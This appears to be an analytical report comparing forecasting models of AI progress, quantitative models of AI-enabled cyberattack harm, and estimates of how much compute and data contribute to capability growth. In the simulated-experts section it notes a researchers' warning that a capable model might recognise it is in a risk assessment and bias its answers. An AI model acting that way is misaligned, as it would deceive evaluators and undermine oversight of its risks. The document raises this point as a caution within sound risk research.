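
Investment responds to returns most directly in GATE, where the planner spends more on AI when it expects AI to add more to future consumption. In the basic version the planner foresees the future perfectly, though users can add uncertainty or make the planner undervalue research. Davidson's model uses a cruder rule, in which investors change their behaviour at a set level of automation. In the AI Futures Model, compute follows a forecast that users supply. A surge in profits from AI coding would pay for more chips in GATE but would leave the supply of chips in the AI Futures Model unchanged unless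 a user edited the forecast.

The rules for automating tasks can have surprising effects. A critic who read the code of Davidson's model found that it derives every automation threshold from only two inputs, the compute needed for 100% automation and the gap between 20% and 100%. Writing that gap as $g=E_{100}/E_{20}$, the threshold for 5% is

$$E_5=E_{20}\,g^{-2.5/7}.$$

Suppose someone raises Davidson's estimate of the compute needed for the hardest tasks by a factor of a thousand, but keeps the estimate for the easiest 20%. Then $g$ rises from $10^4$ to $10^7$, and the threshold for 5% automation falls to about a twelfth of what it was. AI therefore reaches 6% automation, the point at which investors react, about two and a half years earlier. This is a side effect of the formula, and there is no obvious reason why more difficult scientific research should make simple office work easier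 to automate.

GATE's treatment of tasks has a different weakness. *GATE* concedes that its list of tasks is fixed, so no new kinds of work appear, and that the model ignores the supply and quality of data. The reviewer mainly objected that GATE effectively leaves out superhuman speed or quality. A real system that had learned every task on the list could keep improving and do research far faster than people. A forecaster who expects most of the change to come after full automation will find little of it in GATE.

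### Exchanging inputs

One way to separate inputs from structure is to run each model on the other's inputs. Suppose that model A projects that AI will do 10% of office work by 2030 and model B projects 40%. The builders exchange inputs and get these results:

| | A's inputs | B's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 16% |
| Model B | 22% | 40% |

Model B's projection is 30 percentage points higher than model A's. Replacing A's inputs with B's adds 6 points, and then replacing A's equations with B's adds the other 24. Replacing the equations first adds 12 points, and the inputs then add 18. Inputs therefore explain either a fifth or three fifths of the gap, depending on the order. Averaging the two orders gives 12 points to inputs and 18 to structure.

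The average is a reasonable summary, but it doesn't show why the models differ. B's inputs add 6 points in model A and 18 in model B, so model B responds three times as strongly to the same information. A team trying to reduce the disagreement should examine why model B is so responsive.

Nobody appears to have published a full exchange of inputs between Davidson's model, GATE and the AI Futures Model. Such an exchange would be difficult because some inputs to one model have no counterpart in another. For example, GATE has no setting for research taste, and the AI Futures Model has none for how easily workers change jobs.

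In 2025 a forecaster reran Davidson's model with newer inputs but left its equations unchanged. One change used Epoch AI's data on training runs and algorithms, which implied that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original. This moved the projected date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The other change assumed that AI systems of late 2024 could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks, which reduced the compute needed for full automation from $10^{36}$ to about $2\times10^{32}$ FLOP. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and both together moved it to late 2028.

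Here too the order matters, because faster growth brings the date forward by about five years if it is applied first but only about three if it is applied after the lower threshold, which leaves less distance to cover. Averaged over the two orders, growth accounts for about four of the eleven years and the lower threshold for about seven. The 2.5% was a rough judgement, so most of the shift depends on a number that the forecaster could hardly measure. After allowing for limits on spending and trying faster and slower cases, the forecaster settled on a mean of 2030 and a range from 2026 to 2035.

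Changing only the inputs moved Davidson's date by eleven years. The original date was six years later than GATE's, and different inputs could account for that gap, so it is not evidence that the two models' equations disagree. Finding out whether the equations also disagree would require running both models on the same data.

The critic of Davidson's model instead changed part of the structure, so that the thresholds below 20% no longer depended on how hard the most difficult tasks were. The critic chose the new formula to roughly match the old thresholds under Davidson's best guesses, so the two versions nearly agreed on those inputs. The critic then assumed that one clever change to the algorithms would take AI from 20% to 100% automation. This assumption brought full automation forward by a little over a year in the original version and by 3.4 years in the rewritten one. A comparison that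 used only Davidson's inputs would have missed this difference, so an intercomparison should run the models on several quite different sets of inputs.

The reviewer of GATE tried its public version and found that even the 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than the reviewer's own median view. The reviewer suspected that no change of parameters would remove the difference. If so, the disagreement is structural. This is an informed impression rather than a test, because the reviewer spent about three hours on the whole review, skimmed some sections and had trouble with the website.

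Some settings are hard to classify as either inputs or structure. The AI Futures Model originally relied on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. One parameter controls whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last. Suppose ten doublings remain and the next takes four months. The total is 40 months if every doubling takes equally long, 26 months if each takes 10% less time than the one before, and 64 months if each takes 10% longer.

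This parameter is a number in a settings file, but changing it changes the shape of the curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports, without endorsing the result, that changing it could move the date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The note's own model has eight parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Model, which makes it easier to see which one moves the date. But 99% automation of AI research in 2032 is a different milestone from an automated coder in early 2032, so the similar dates don't show that the two models agree.

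### How the AI Futures Model has changed

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts by changing both the structure of its models and their inputs. A structural change came with the December 2025 model. The previous model gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for an AI that codes better than the best humans, and the new one gave roughly 2032. The group attributed most of this three-to-five-year delay to better modelling of how AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and less of it to new evidence.

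In April 2026, by contrast, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Part of the change came from data. The forecasters switched to a newer version of METR's time horizons, added results for three recent models, and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). After seeing how well Claude Opus 4.6 performed, Kokotajlo also shortened the tasks he assumed an automated coder would need to complete with an 80% success rate, from those that take a person three years to those that take one.

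The group gives no figures for how much each change contributed, but a rough calculation is possible. Cutting the required task length from three years to one removes

$$\log_2 3\approx1.6$$

doublings. At the old doubling time this saves about nine months, and at the new one about six. Kokotajlo's median moved by roughly eighteen months, so the lower requirement could account for between a third and a half of the shift, with the rest coming from the new data and the faster trend. The true share is probably smaller. The model usually assumes that later doublings take less time, and the lower requirement removes the last ones. Lifland's median also moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's, although the update lists no change to his requirement.

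The data and the requirement are also not fully independent. Kokotajlo changed the requirement because of Opus 4.6's performance, so that performance affected the forecast both through the measured trend and through his view of how much skill coding requires. This is legitimate if Opus 4.6 was more useful than its measured horizon implied. Otherwise, he may have counted the same evidence twice.

By August the group had grown dissatisfied with time horizons, because nobody knew which horizon an automated coder would need. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* added two other methods, one based on company revenue and one based on uplift, which here means the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If $U_0$ is uplift today, $U^*$ is the uplift of an automated coder, and $U-1$ doubles every $d$ months, the automated coder arrives after

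$$t=d\,\log_2\frac{U^*-1}{U_0-1}$$

months. Kokotajlo estimated that $U_0=2$, $U^*=20$ and $d=5$, which gives 21 months, or May 2028.

The projected date depends heavily on $U_0$, and the evidence for its value is poor. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4, while a METR study found values between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expect AI to help were less willing to take part. With the same equation, starting from 4 brings the date forward to autumn 2027, while starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, delays it to spring 2030.

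The three people who published August forecasts also shared one model. Their median dates for the automated coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). The 26-month spread therefore comes from their parameters, the weights they gave to the three methods, and the corrections they made by hand. Lifland, for example, added time for undiscovered mistakes and possible data shortages. These corrections are also a kind of structure, since they stand in for processes that the equations omit.

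The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. The group admits that its earlier forecasts were unclear on this point, so some of the shift in its forecasts since April may reflect a change in the question.

### The November revision

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) reports the team's largest recent change to its forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo, the team's most aggressive forecaster, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, everyone on the team expected one during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

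METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic was the main reason. From the report's estimates, the team calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the AI Futures Model gave a less than 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

A surprise of this size could mean that some inputs or the equations were wrong. The team first treated it as a problem with the inputs, so it kept the model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match the 1.7-fold acceleration. Under Kokotajlo's August parameters, fewer than 4% of futures would pass this filter. Among the remaining futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, three months away. When the team also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the date moved later, because this requirement implied slower growth than in most of the futures that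 had passed the first filter.

Filtering works well if the model's equations are right and one of the surviving futures resembles the real one, but if the equations are wrong, those futures may match the data for the wrong reasons. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that more compute for experiments is a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, the filter selects futures in which AI is already better at research than it is, and the dates they project are too early.

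Lifland and colleagues looked for changes to the model's parameters and equations that would explain its failure. They had built the model and knew its code best, but they couldn't reach a strong conclusion about whether its inputs or its structure caused the failure. An outsider comparing two models from their published results has much less information.

The team also ran several simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One extended the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line, and another extended Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI performs. Because these methods agree, a simple coding error in the main model would matter less. But their agreement provides little evidence about the step from automated AI research to AI that does everything else, because most of the methods don't address it.

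In the AI Futures Model, an AI that surpasses human AI researchers goes on to match experts in other fields through more AI research. Tadepalli considers this step the main point of disagreement. People who expect slower progress often think the AI would first need data from those fields, which might take years to collect. METR measured progress in AI research, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds. This disagreement is clearly about structure, because both sides could accept the same estimate of Anthropic's acceleration and their forecasts for general superhuman AI could still differ by many years.

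### Shared data and shared people

The groups' estimates are less independent than one might assume from the number of models, because several draw on work by Epoch AI or METR. Epoch AI built both GATE and the interactive version of Davidson's model. Epoch's growth figures caused about half of the 2025 update to Davidson's date if that change is applied first. The AI Futures Model now expresses capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. METR supplied the time horizons for the first version, one of the uplift estimates for the August version, and the report behind the November revision. As with climate models that share an ocean component, an error in a shared source could move several forecasts in the same direction.

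A change in METR's methods has already had a small effect of this kind. The April revision was partly due to the group's switch to METR's newer time horizons, which showed a faster trend than the older ones. Part of the apparent acceleration therefore came from measuring AI differently.

The models also have ideas in common. Davidson took the figure of $10^{36}$ FLOP from Cotra's work, and *GATE* cites Cotra as an inspiration for its link between compute and automation. The AI Futures Model instead extrapolates measured abilities, so agreement between it and GATE would be more informative than agreement between GATE and Davidson's model.

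Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, found it striking that the August methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date for the automated coder. He had guessed the parameters before calculating the results, but he chose all of them himself, and every method used the same compute forecast. The project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

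Data from inside AI companies offer a partial check on these shared sources. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay, compares forecasts based on METR's horizons and Epoch AI's index with figures on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI. It finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict. The essay suggests that benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can score and that are tidier than real work.

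If that explanation is right, every model anchored to those benchmarks has the same fault, and swapping their inputs would not reveal it. The essay uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less detail than OpenAI, while METR's report concerns Anthropic alone. Both could be accurate if AI is speeding up research much more at one company than at the others. Modellers could test how much this matters by running each model once with METR's data and once with figures from inside OpenAI and Google.

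## How models turn AI capability into expected harm

Harm models extend models of AI progress by adding attackers, victims and losses to a given level of capability. AI companies mostly skip this step. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds and call for safeguards when a system crosses one. But Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. A company that knows only the score can't tell how much harm its safeguards prevent.

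SaferAI and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley have both tested their harm models on cyberattacks. SaferAI estimates expected annual damage, and the Center estimates the probability that a risk has crossed a threshold.

### Expected annual harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out SaferAI's general method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, the expected annual harm is

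$$H=N\,a\,p\,L,$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $a$ is how many attempts each makes in a year, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $L$ is the average loss when it does.

One of the nine scenarios is ransomware aimed at small and medium-sized firms, in which criminals steal and lock a firm's data, then demand payment. Murray and colleagues estimate that without AI, 10 groups each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim 815,000 dollars. That comes to about 104 million dollars a year (they get 102 million because they round down the loss per attack). A fifth of the loss is ransom, and the rest is recovery costs, including downtime.

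They also checked this baseline against the 813 million dollars in ransoms that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted for 2024. If everyone in the ransomware trade earned as much as the members of these groups, ransoms would total about 600 million dollars a year. That is close enough to make the baseline plausible, but the comparison can't test the estimates of what AI adds.

### From benchmark scores to damage

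SaferAI combined types of attacker, target and attack into about 560 possible scenarios and kept nine, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It favoured attacks that have been common in the past, removed unrealistic combinations, and kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to help attackers noticeably. Because of this last rule, the nine are not representative, so a finding that AI increases harm in most of them is weak evidence about cybercrime as a whole.

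The researchers then estimate each term for a world where AI gives attackers no real help, mostly using data from before criminal use of AI was widespread. They divide an attack into steps and multiply the probabilities of success at each step, assuming that the previous step succeeded. A specialist reviews every baseline. To test whether reviewers would notice mistakes, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was only one test of one person.

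SaferAI then linked its risk model to AI capability using two benchmarks, Cybench (40 tasks from security contests) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). It ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. For each task, experts estimate the chance that attackers with full access to an AI system would complete a given step of the attack, if that task were the hardest the system could reliably solve. The ransomware scenario has ten such parameters, so each expert gives 50 estimates, each with a plausible range. The experts then discuss and revise their answers. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part.

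This is the weakest step in the method, because no data connect benchmark scores to the results of real attacks. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, yet amateur phishing, which depends on deception, shows the largest uplift of the nine scenarios with the AI of October 2025.

Finally, SaferAI fits a probability distribution to each estimate and simulates the whole model many times. For quantities such as the number of attackers, it uses a distribution with lowest value $l$, most likely value $m$ and highest value $u$, whose mean is

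$$\mu=\frac{l+4m+u}{6}.$$

Projected harm therefore depends on the expert's range as well as their best guess. If an expert thinks 10 groups are most likely but that there could be anywhere from 5 to 75, the mean is 20. If the expert keeps the same best guess but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the mean falls to 10 and the projected harm falls too.

In the ransomware scenario, the most likely annual harm with the AI of October 2025 is $103 million, with a 90% range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. With AI that can solve even the hardest benchmark tasks, the most likely harm rises to $196 million. This increase, a factor of about two, is far smaller than the uncertainty at a fixed level of capability, where the ends of the 90% range differ by a factor of about 200.

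Multiplying the best guesses for the AI of October 2025 gives 258 million, compared with a baseline of 102 million calculated the same way. The 103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, so its closeness to the baseline does not mean that AI makes no difference.

### How the uplift divides

To divide the uplift among the four terms, Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, which average a term's contribution over every order in which the terms could change. They work with the logarithm of harm, so the order makes no difference. If $x_i^0$ is the value of term $i$ without AI and $x_i^1$ is its value with AI, the term's share is

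$$\phi_i=\frac{\ln(x_i^1/x_i^0)}{\sum_j\left|\ln(x_j^1/x_j^0)\right|}.$$

A term that AI reduces has a negative share.

With the AI of October 2025, expected harm exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. No single term dominated across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because more attempts increase the risk of being caught. The chance of success rose in seven scenarios, and the number of attacks rose most in amateur phishing and in data theft for extortion. In state espionage, all four terms fell.

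The published estimates for ransomware against smaller firms are detailed enough for a rough calculation. The table uses the most likely value of each parameter:

| | No AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks | Share of uplift, October 2025 | Share of uplift, hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 | 20% | 33% |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 | 8% | 13% |
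| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% | 59% | 46% |
| Loss per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million | 13% | 9% |
| Expected annual harm | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million | | |

The chance of success contributes most at both levels of capability, but the number of groups becomes more important as AI improves. Murray and colleagues use the means from their simulations rather than most likely values, so their own shares for this scenario will differ from these. The October 2025 column was soon out of date because it assumes an AI system that solves 55% of Cybench, and the best score had reached 82% by the end of that year.

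SaferAI compared pairs of scenarios to see whether AI lets attackers move on to larger victims. It found no clear sign of this for ransomware, where the number of groups attacking small firms rose but the number attacking large ones hardly changed. The results for infrastructure were mixed, because more attackers targeted large facilities but successful attacks increased more at small ones.

### Simulated experts

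Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware against smaller firms, because a single scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work. SaferAI also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimate the effect in all nine scenarios by answering as five different cybersecurity specialists. The shares in the table come from these simulated experts.

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and always within 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the loss per attack, were up to 70% lower. The model multiplies its terms, so these differences compound. If the estimates of attackers, attempts and losses were all 70% too low, the expected harm would be 97% too low. In the full model, the human experts' estimates in some cases produced an increase in total risk more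 than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimates did.

If simulated experts underestimate AI's effect on quantities but not on probabilities, they also attribute too much of the uplift to the chance of success and too little to the other three terms. Human experts would probably have given the numbers of groups and attempts more weight in the table. The other eight scenarios may have the same bias, but nobody can check because no human panel has estimated them.

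The simulated experts also sometimes erred by giving a lower uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, although they had been told that the AI system could solve every easier task too. In the two scenarios where total harm fell, espionage and ransomware against large firms, they argued that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline, which lowers the mean in the way described above, so part of the apparent fall in harm is an artefact of those ranges.

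Human experts are a poor standard of accuracy, though. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability. Experts who are far from the group's view ought to be less certain, but the correlation between their distance from it and the width of their ranges averaged only 0.38. In an earlier test described by Murray and colleagues, the language model agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts, so agreement with humans depends partly on which experts the researchers ask.

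Jackson and colleagues also warn in their workshop paper that using language models to judge the danger of language models is circular. A more capable system might recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and bias its answers. They recommend combining automated estimates with human oversight. A sensible minimum would be for human experts to estimate a few parameters in every scenario, particularly the quantities, where experts and language models disagree most.

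### Capability and deployment in the formula

In SaferAI's model, all four terms depend on the benchmark score, so the model can be used to attribute harm to capability, but not yet to deployment, because it assumes that every attacker has full access to the AI system. In reality, access and price affect some terms more than others. The chance of success depends mainly on what the AI can do and how good the defences are. The number of attackers depends on capability, since better AI lets less skilled people take part, and on whether those people have access to it. The number of attempts depends partly on how fast and cheap the AI is to run.

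Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that attackers get unrestricted access. They left it out because determined attackers can currently get around most safeguards. The factor should apply only to the uplift, since attackers without AI would still do the baseline damage. If $q$ is the fraction of attackers with access and $C$ is capability, a simple version is

$$H=H_0+q\,[H_1(C)-H_0],$$

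where $H_0$ is the harm without AI and $H_1(C)$ is the harm if every attacker has full access.

This is the smallest change that would let the model separate the two drivers. The effect of wider access would then depend on how capable the AI is. With the figures in the table, raising access from 20% to 60% adds about $62 million a year with the AI of October 2025, and $194 million with AI that solves the hardest tasks.

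The formula doesn't include compute or data, so to attribute harm to them, an analyst has to combine this model with a model of capability. Errors in the capability model will carry over into this one.

### A network for risk thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) starts from the thresholds that AI companies had published by late 2025, most of which were qualitative. Anthropic, for example, set a threshold for AI that could "significantly enhance" sophisticated attacks, but did not say how much enhancement counts as significant. Magic, a smaller developer, was more precise in places, with a threshold that included a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's costs. Jackson and colleagues want quantitative thresholds so that a company or regulator can tell when a system is approaching one.

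One proposal uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values its direct causes can take. Analysts choose a threshold, identify the variables that affect it, and fill in the tables from benchmarks, tests by simulated attackers and expert judgement. They update the probabilities when new evidence arrives.

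Suppose that a regulator worries about annual phishing losses above some limit, and that the probability of exceeding it depends on two things:

| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| Low AI capability | 10% | 5% |
| High AI capability | 60% | 20% |

Suppose high capability has a 40% chance, strong defences have a 50% chance, and the two are independent. The probability of crossing the threshold is then 20.5%. A new AI system passes a test that 90% of highly capable systems pass but only 20% of others do. By Bayes' rule, the chance that its capability is high rises from 40% to 75%, and the probability of crossing the threshold rises to 32%. If defences were certain to be strong, the probability of crossing would fall to 16%. A regulator with a 25% limit could therefore allow the system on condition that defences improve first.

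The diagram's arrows can't form a loop, so a basic network can't show attackers and defenders repeatedly reacting to one another. The tables also grow quickly, since an effect with ten causes, each with two possible states, needs 1,024 probabilities, and there is little data to estimate them. Jackson and colleagues illustrate their method with phishing, and other kinds of attack would need their own variables.

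### Comparing the two approaches

The models are hard to compare mainly because the groups built them to answer different questions. The mathematics is less of an obstacle, since SaferAI's model is also technically a Bayesian network.

| | SaferAI | Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | What a common protocol would fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Average annual loss in dollars | Probability that a risk crosses a threshold | Both outputs, for the same year and region |
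| Coverage | Nine kinds of cyberattack | Phishing, as a case study | A list of attackers, targets and kinds of attack |
| AI capability | Hardest task solved on each of two benchmarks | Benchmarks and other evaluations | The same AI systems, test results and level of access |
| Defenders | Don't adapt | Variables in the network | One run with fixed defences and one in which they adapt |

SaferAI's distribution describes uncertainty about the average loss, so it can't be converted directly into the probability of crossing a threshold. Suppose that an attack costing 40 billion dollars happens once every 20 years, for an average loss of 2 billion a year. Even if everyone agreed on that average, there would still be about a 5% chance that losses exceed 10 billion in any one year. To report that chance, SaferAI would have to model how losses vary from year to year, including the rare, very large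 losses that Murray and colleagues think their method underestimates.

The baseline can change a headline figure just as much. In the ransomware table, AI that solves the hardest tasks multiplies harm by 5.7 compared with no AI, but by only 2.3 compared with the AI of October 2025. For a kind of attack that doesn't happen without AI, the no-AI baseline is zero, so the multiple is undefined. A protocol should therefore have modelling groups report harm in dollars as well as relative uplift, and should specify the baseline year and the AI available to attackers that year.

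Most current models also treat their parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others, and a higher chance of success should attract more attackers. Suppose there are either 10 or 30 attackers and the chance of success is either 2% or 10%, with each value equally likely. If the two are unrelated, one attempt by each attacker produces 1.2 successes on average. If the high values always occur together, the average is 1.6, a third higher. SaferAI partly addresses this by tying its estimates to benchmark scores and drawing each simulated set of values from a single expert, but it doesn't model how the chance of success affects the number of attackers. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, so modelling every relationship would be laborious. A protocol could instead require one run with independent parameters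 and one with strongly correlated parameters.

SaferAI's projections assume that defences stay fixed, which probably makes them too high, at least over several years. SaferAI left out defenders' reactions because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. If defenders kept an attack's chance of success at 6.4%, AI that solves the hardest tasks would multiply ransomware harm by 2.6 instead of 5.7. Almost half of the attributed uplift would disappear, and the number of attacker groups would become the largest contributor.

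Even with all of this fixed, the two groups could get different results because they asked different experts. A protocol should therefore have one panel estimate the parameters that the models share, and each group should run its model with the panel's estimates as well as its own. Parameters that only one of the models has would still cause differences.

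## How much of the growth in capability is due to compute and to data

Compute and data contribute to harm mostly by making AI systems more capable, so attributing harm to each requires first estimating how much each contributed to the growth in capability. Researchers who have tried this for language models have reached very different answers, partly because companies publish little about how they train their models. Even with better records, the contributions would be hard to separate, because developers who buy more compute normally use part of it to process more data, and because some algorithms save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

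### Dividing one increase in compute

Scaling laws are equations that predict a model's errors from the size of its training run. The best-known one takes its name from Chinchilla, a language model from 2022:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}},\qquad K\approx 6ND.$$

The loss $L$ measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and $N$ is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). $D$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and $K$ is training compute in FLOP. The other letters are constants, including $E$, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the data grow.

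Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, showed that the constants first published for this law were wrong, partly because the fitting software had stopped too early. They recovered 240 training runs from a chart in the original paper and fitted the equation again:

$$L=1.8172+\frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}}+\frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}.$$

The old constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, the ratio Chinchilla's developers used.

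Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about $5.9\times10^{23}$ FLOP. Suppose a developer gets a hundred times as much compute. The corrected equation gives these losses:

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 |
| 100 times the compute, all for a larger model | 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1.909 |
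| 100 times the compute, all for more data | 70 billion | 140 trillion | 1.913 |
| 100 times the compute, for both equally | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 |

The balanced run does best, so a developer who follows the scaling law uses ten times as much data with a hundred times as much compute. If the developer can't get more text, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss only about as much as a twentyfold increase would with enough data. No model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, however large, could reach a loss below 1.892, and a balanced run reaches that loss with about 60 times Chinchilla's compute.

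In the balanced run, the larger model accounts for 51% of the improvement and the extra data for 49%. Both require more compute, so these figures are not the shares of compute and data. Changing data alone means keeping compute fixed, so ten times as much data requires a model a tenth of the size, which raises the loss to 2.031. Averaged over the two orders in which compute and data could change, compute then accounts for 120% of the improvement and data for minus 20%.

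Both calculations are correct. The first gives the value of extra text to a developer who has enough compute to process it, and the second gives its value to a developer whose compute budget is fixed and who had already chosen the best balance. Anyone who publishes a figure for the share of capability growth due to data should say what they held constant.

The equation is only an approximation. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports nearly identical constants from 245 runs but finds that more flexible statistical methods predict the losses better. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which the effects of model size and data depend on each other. In one test, its errors when extrapolating to larger models were about a third of the Chinchilla law's, though it did little better far outside the range of the data. If such a law is right, there is no single way to divide the improvement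 even between model size and data. There is also no agreed way to convert a fall of 0.09 in loss into skill at writing malware or planning an experiment.

### Dividing past progress

The simplest reason to think that compute has contributed most to the growth in capability is its rapid growth. Bengio and colleagues report that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while algorithmic efficiency has improved by a factor of two to six. Sarma and colleagues count compute trends among the few forecasting inputs with real predictive value, because these trends follow from hardware economics.

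Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known attempt to divide the gains. They collected about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted standard texts. They then fitted a scaling law in which better algorithms act like extra parameters and extra data:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=N\,e^{g_N t},\qquad D_{\text{eff}}=D\,e^{g_D t},$$

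where $t$ is the time since a reference year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. From 2014 to 2023, that amounts to a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, while compute itself grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined growth.

The researchers also calculated Shapley values for the fall in prediction error between pairs of models. They attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to scaling up compute and 5% to 40% to algorithms. Their results for GPT-3, the OpenAI model that they date to 2021, show what these totals contain:

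| Compared with | Larger model | More data | Better use of parameters | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recurrent network from 2012 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| An LSTM from 2016 | 64.1% | 25.2% | 1.4% | 9.3% |
| A transformer from 2018 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 0.8% | 6.4% |

LSTMs are an older kind of network, and transformers are the design behind most current language models. Ho and colleagues count both larger models and more data as compute scaling, so they attribute 81% of the improvement in the first row to compute. If the two data columns are added together instead, data accounts for 49% of the same improvement. The figures overlap because both include the 32.4% for more data.

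The last column is also hard to interpret. Ho and colleagues couldn't tell whether newer models needed less data because of better algorithms or better data. Developers had tended to scale up and adopt new algorithms at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate statistically. The study also leaves out everything developers do to a model after its initial training, which has become much more important since 2023.

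Later estimates of algorithmic efficiency have widened the range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty matches its capability. Researchers can then estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls, even when old and new models were tested on different benchmarks.

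According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the study's main method gives a sixfold improvement in efficiency a year, with intervals reaching from 2 to 50 across different families of models. A second statistical method gives a factor of 20, and direct comparisons of models give anything from 2 to 400. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves by a factor of $g$. Compute's share of the growth in effective compute is

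$$\frac{\ln 5}{\ln 5+\ln g},$$

which is 70% if $g=2$, 47% if $g=6$ and 29% if $g=50$. With a range this wide, the evidence doesn't even settle whether compute contributes more than half.

Some of the estimates could be biased as well as imprecise. The 2024 study assumed that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the study's growth rate as much as nine times too high. In Epoch AI's post, a researcher who worked on both studies concedes that the criticism may be devastating. His best guess, including improvements after initial training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

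### Algorithms that need scale

These estimates mostly treat an improvement in algorithms as a multiplier on compute that is the same for small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training small models. It let the multiplier, $f$, depend on the amount of compute. If an old algorithm needs compute $K$ to reach some level of performance, the new one needs $K/f(K)$.

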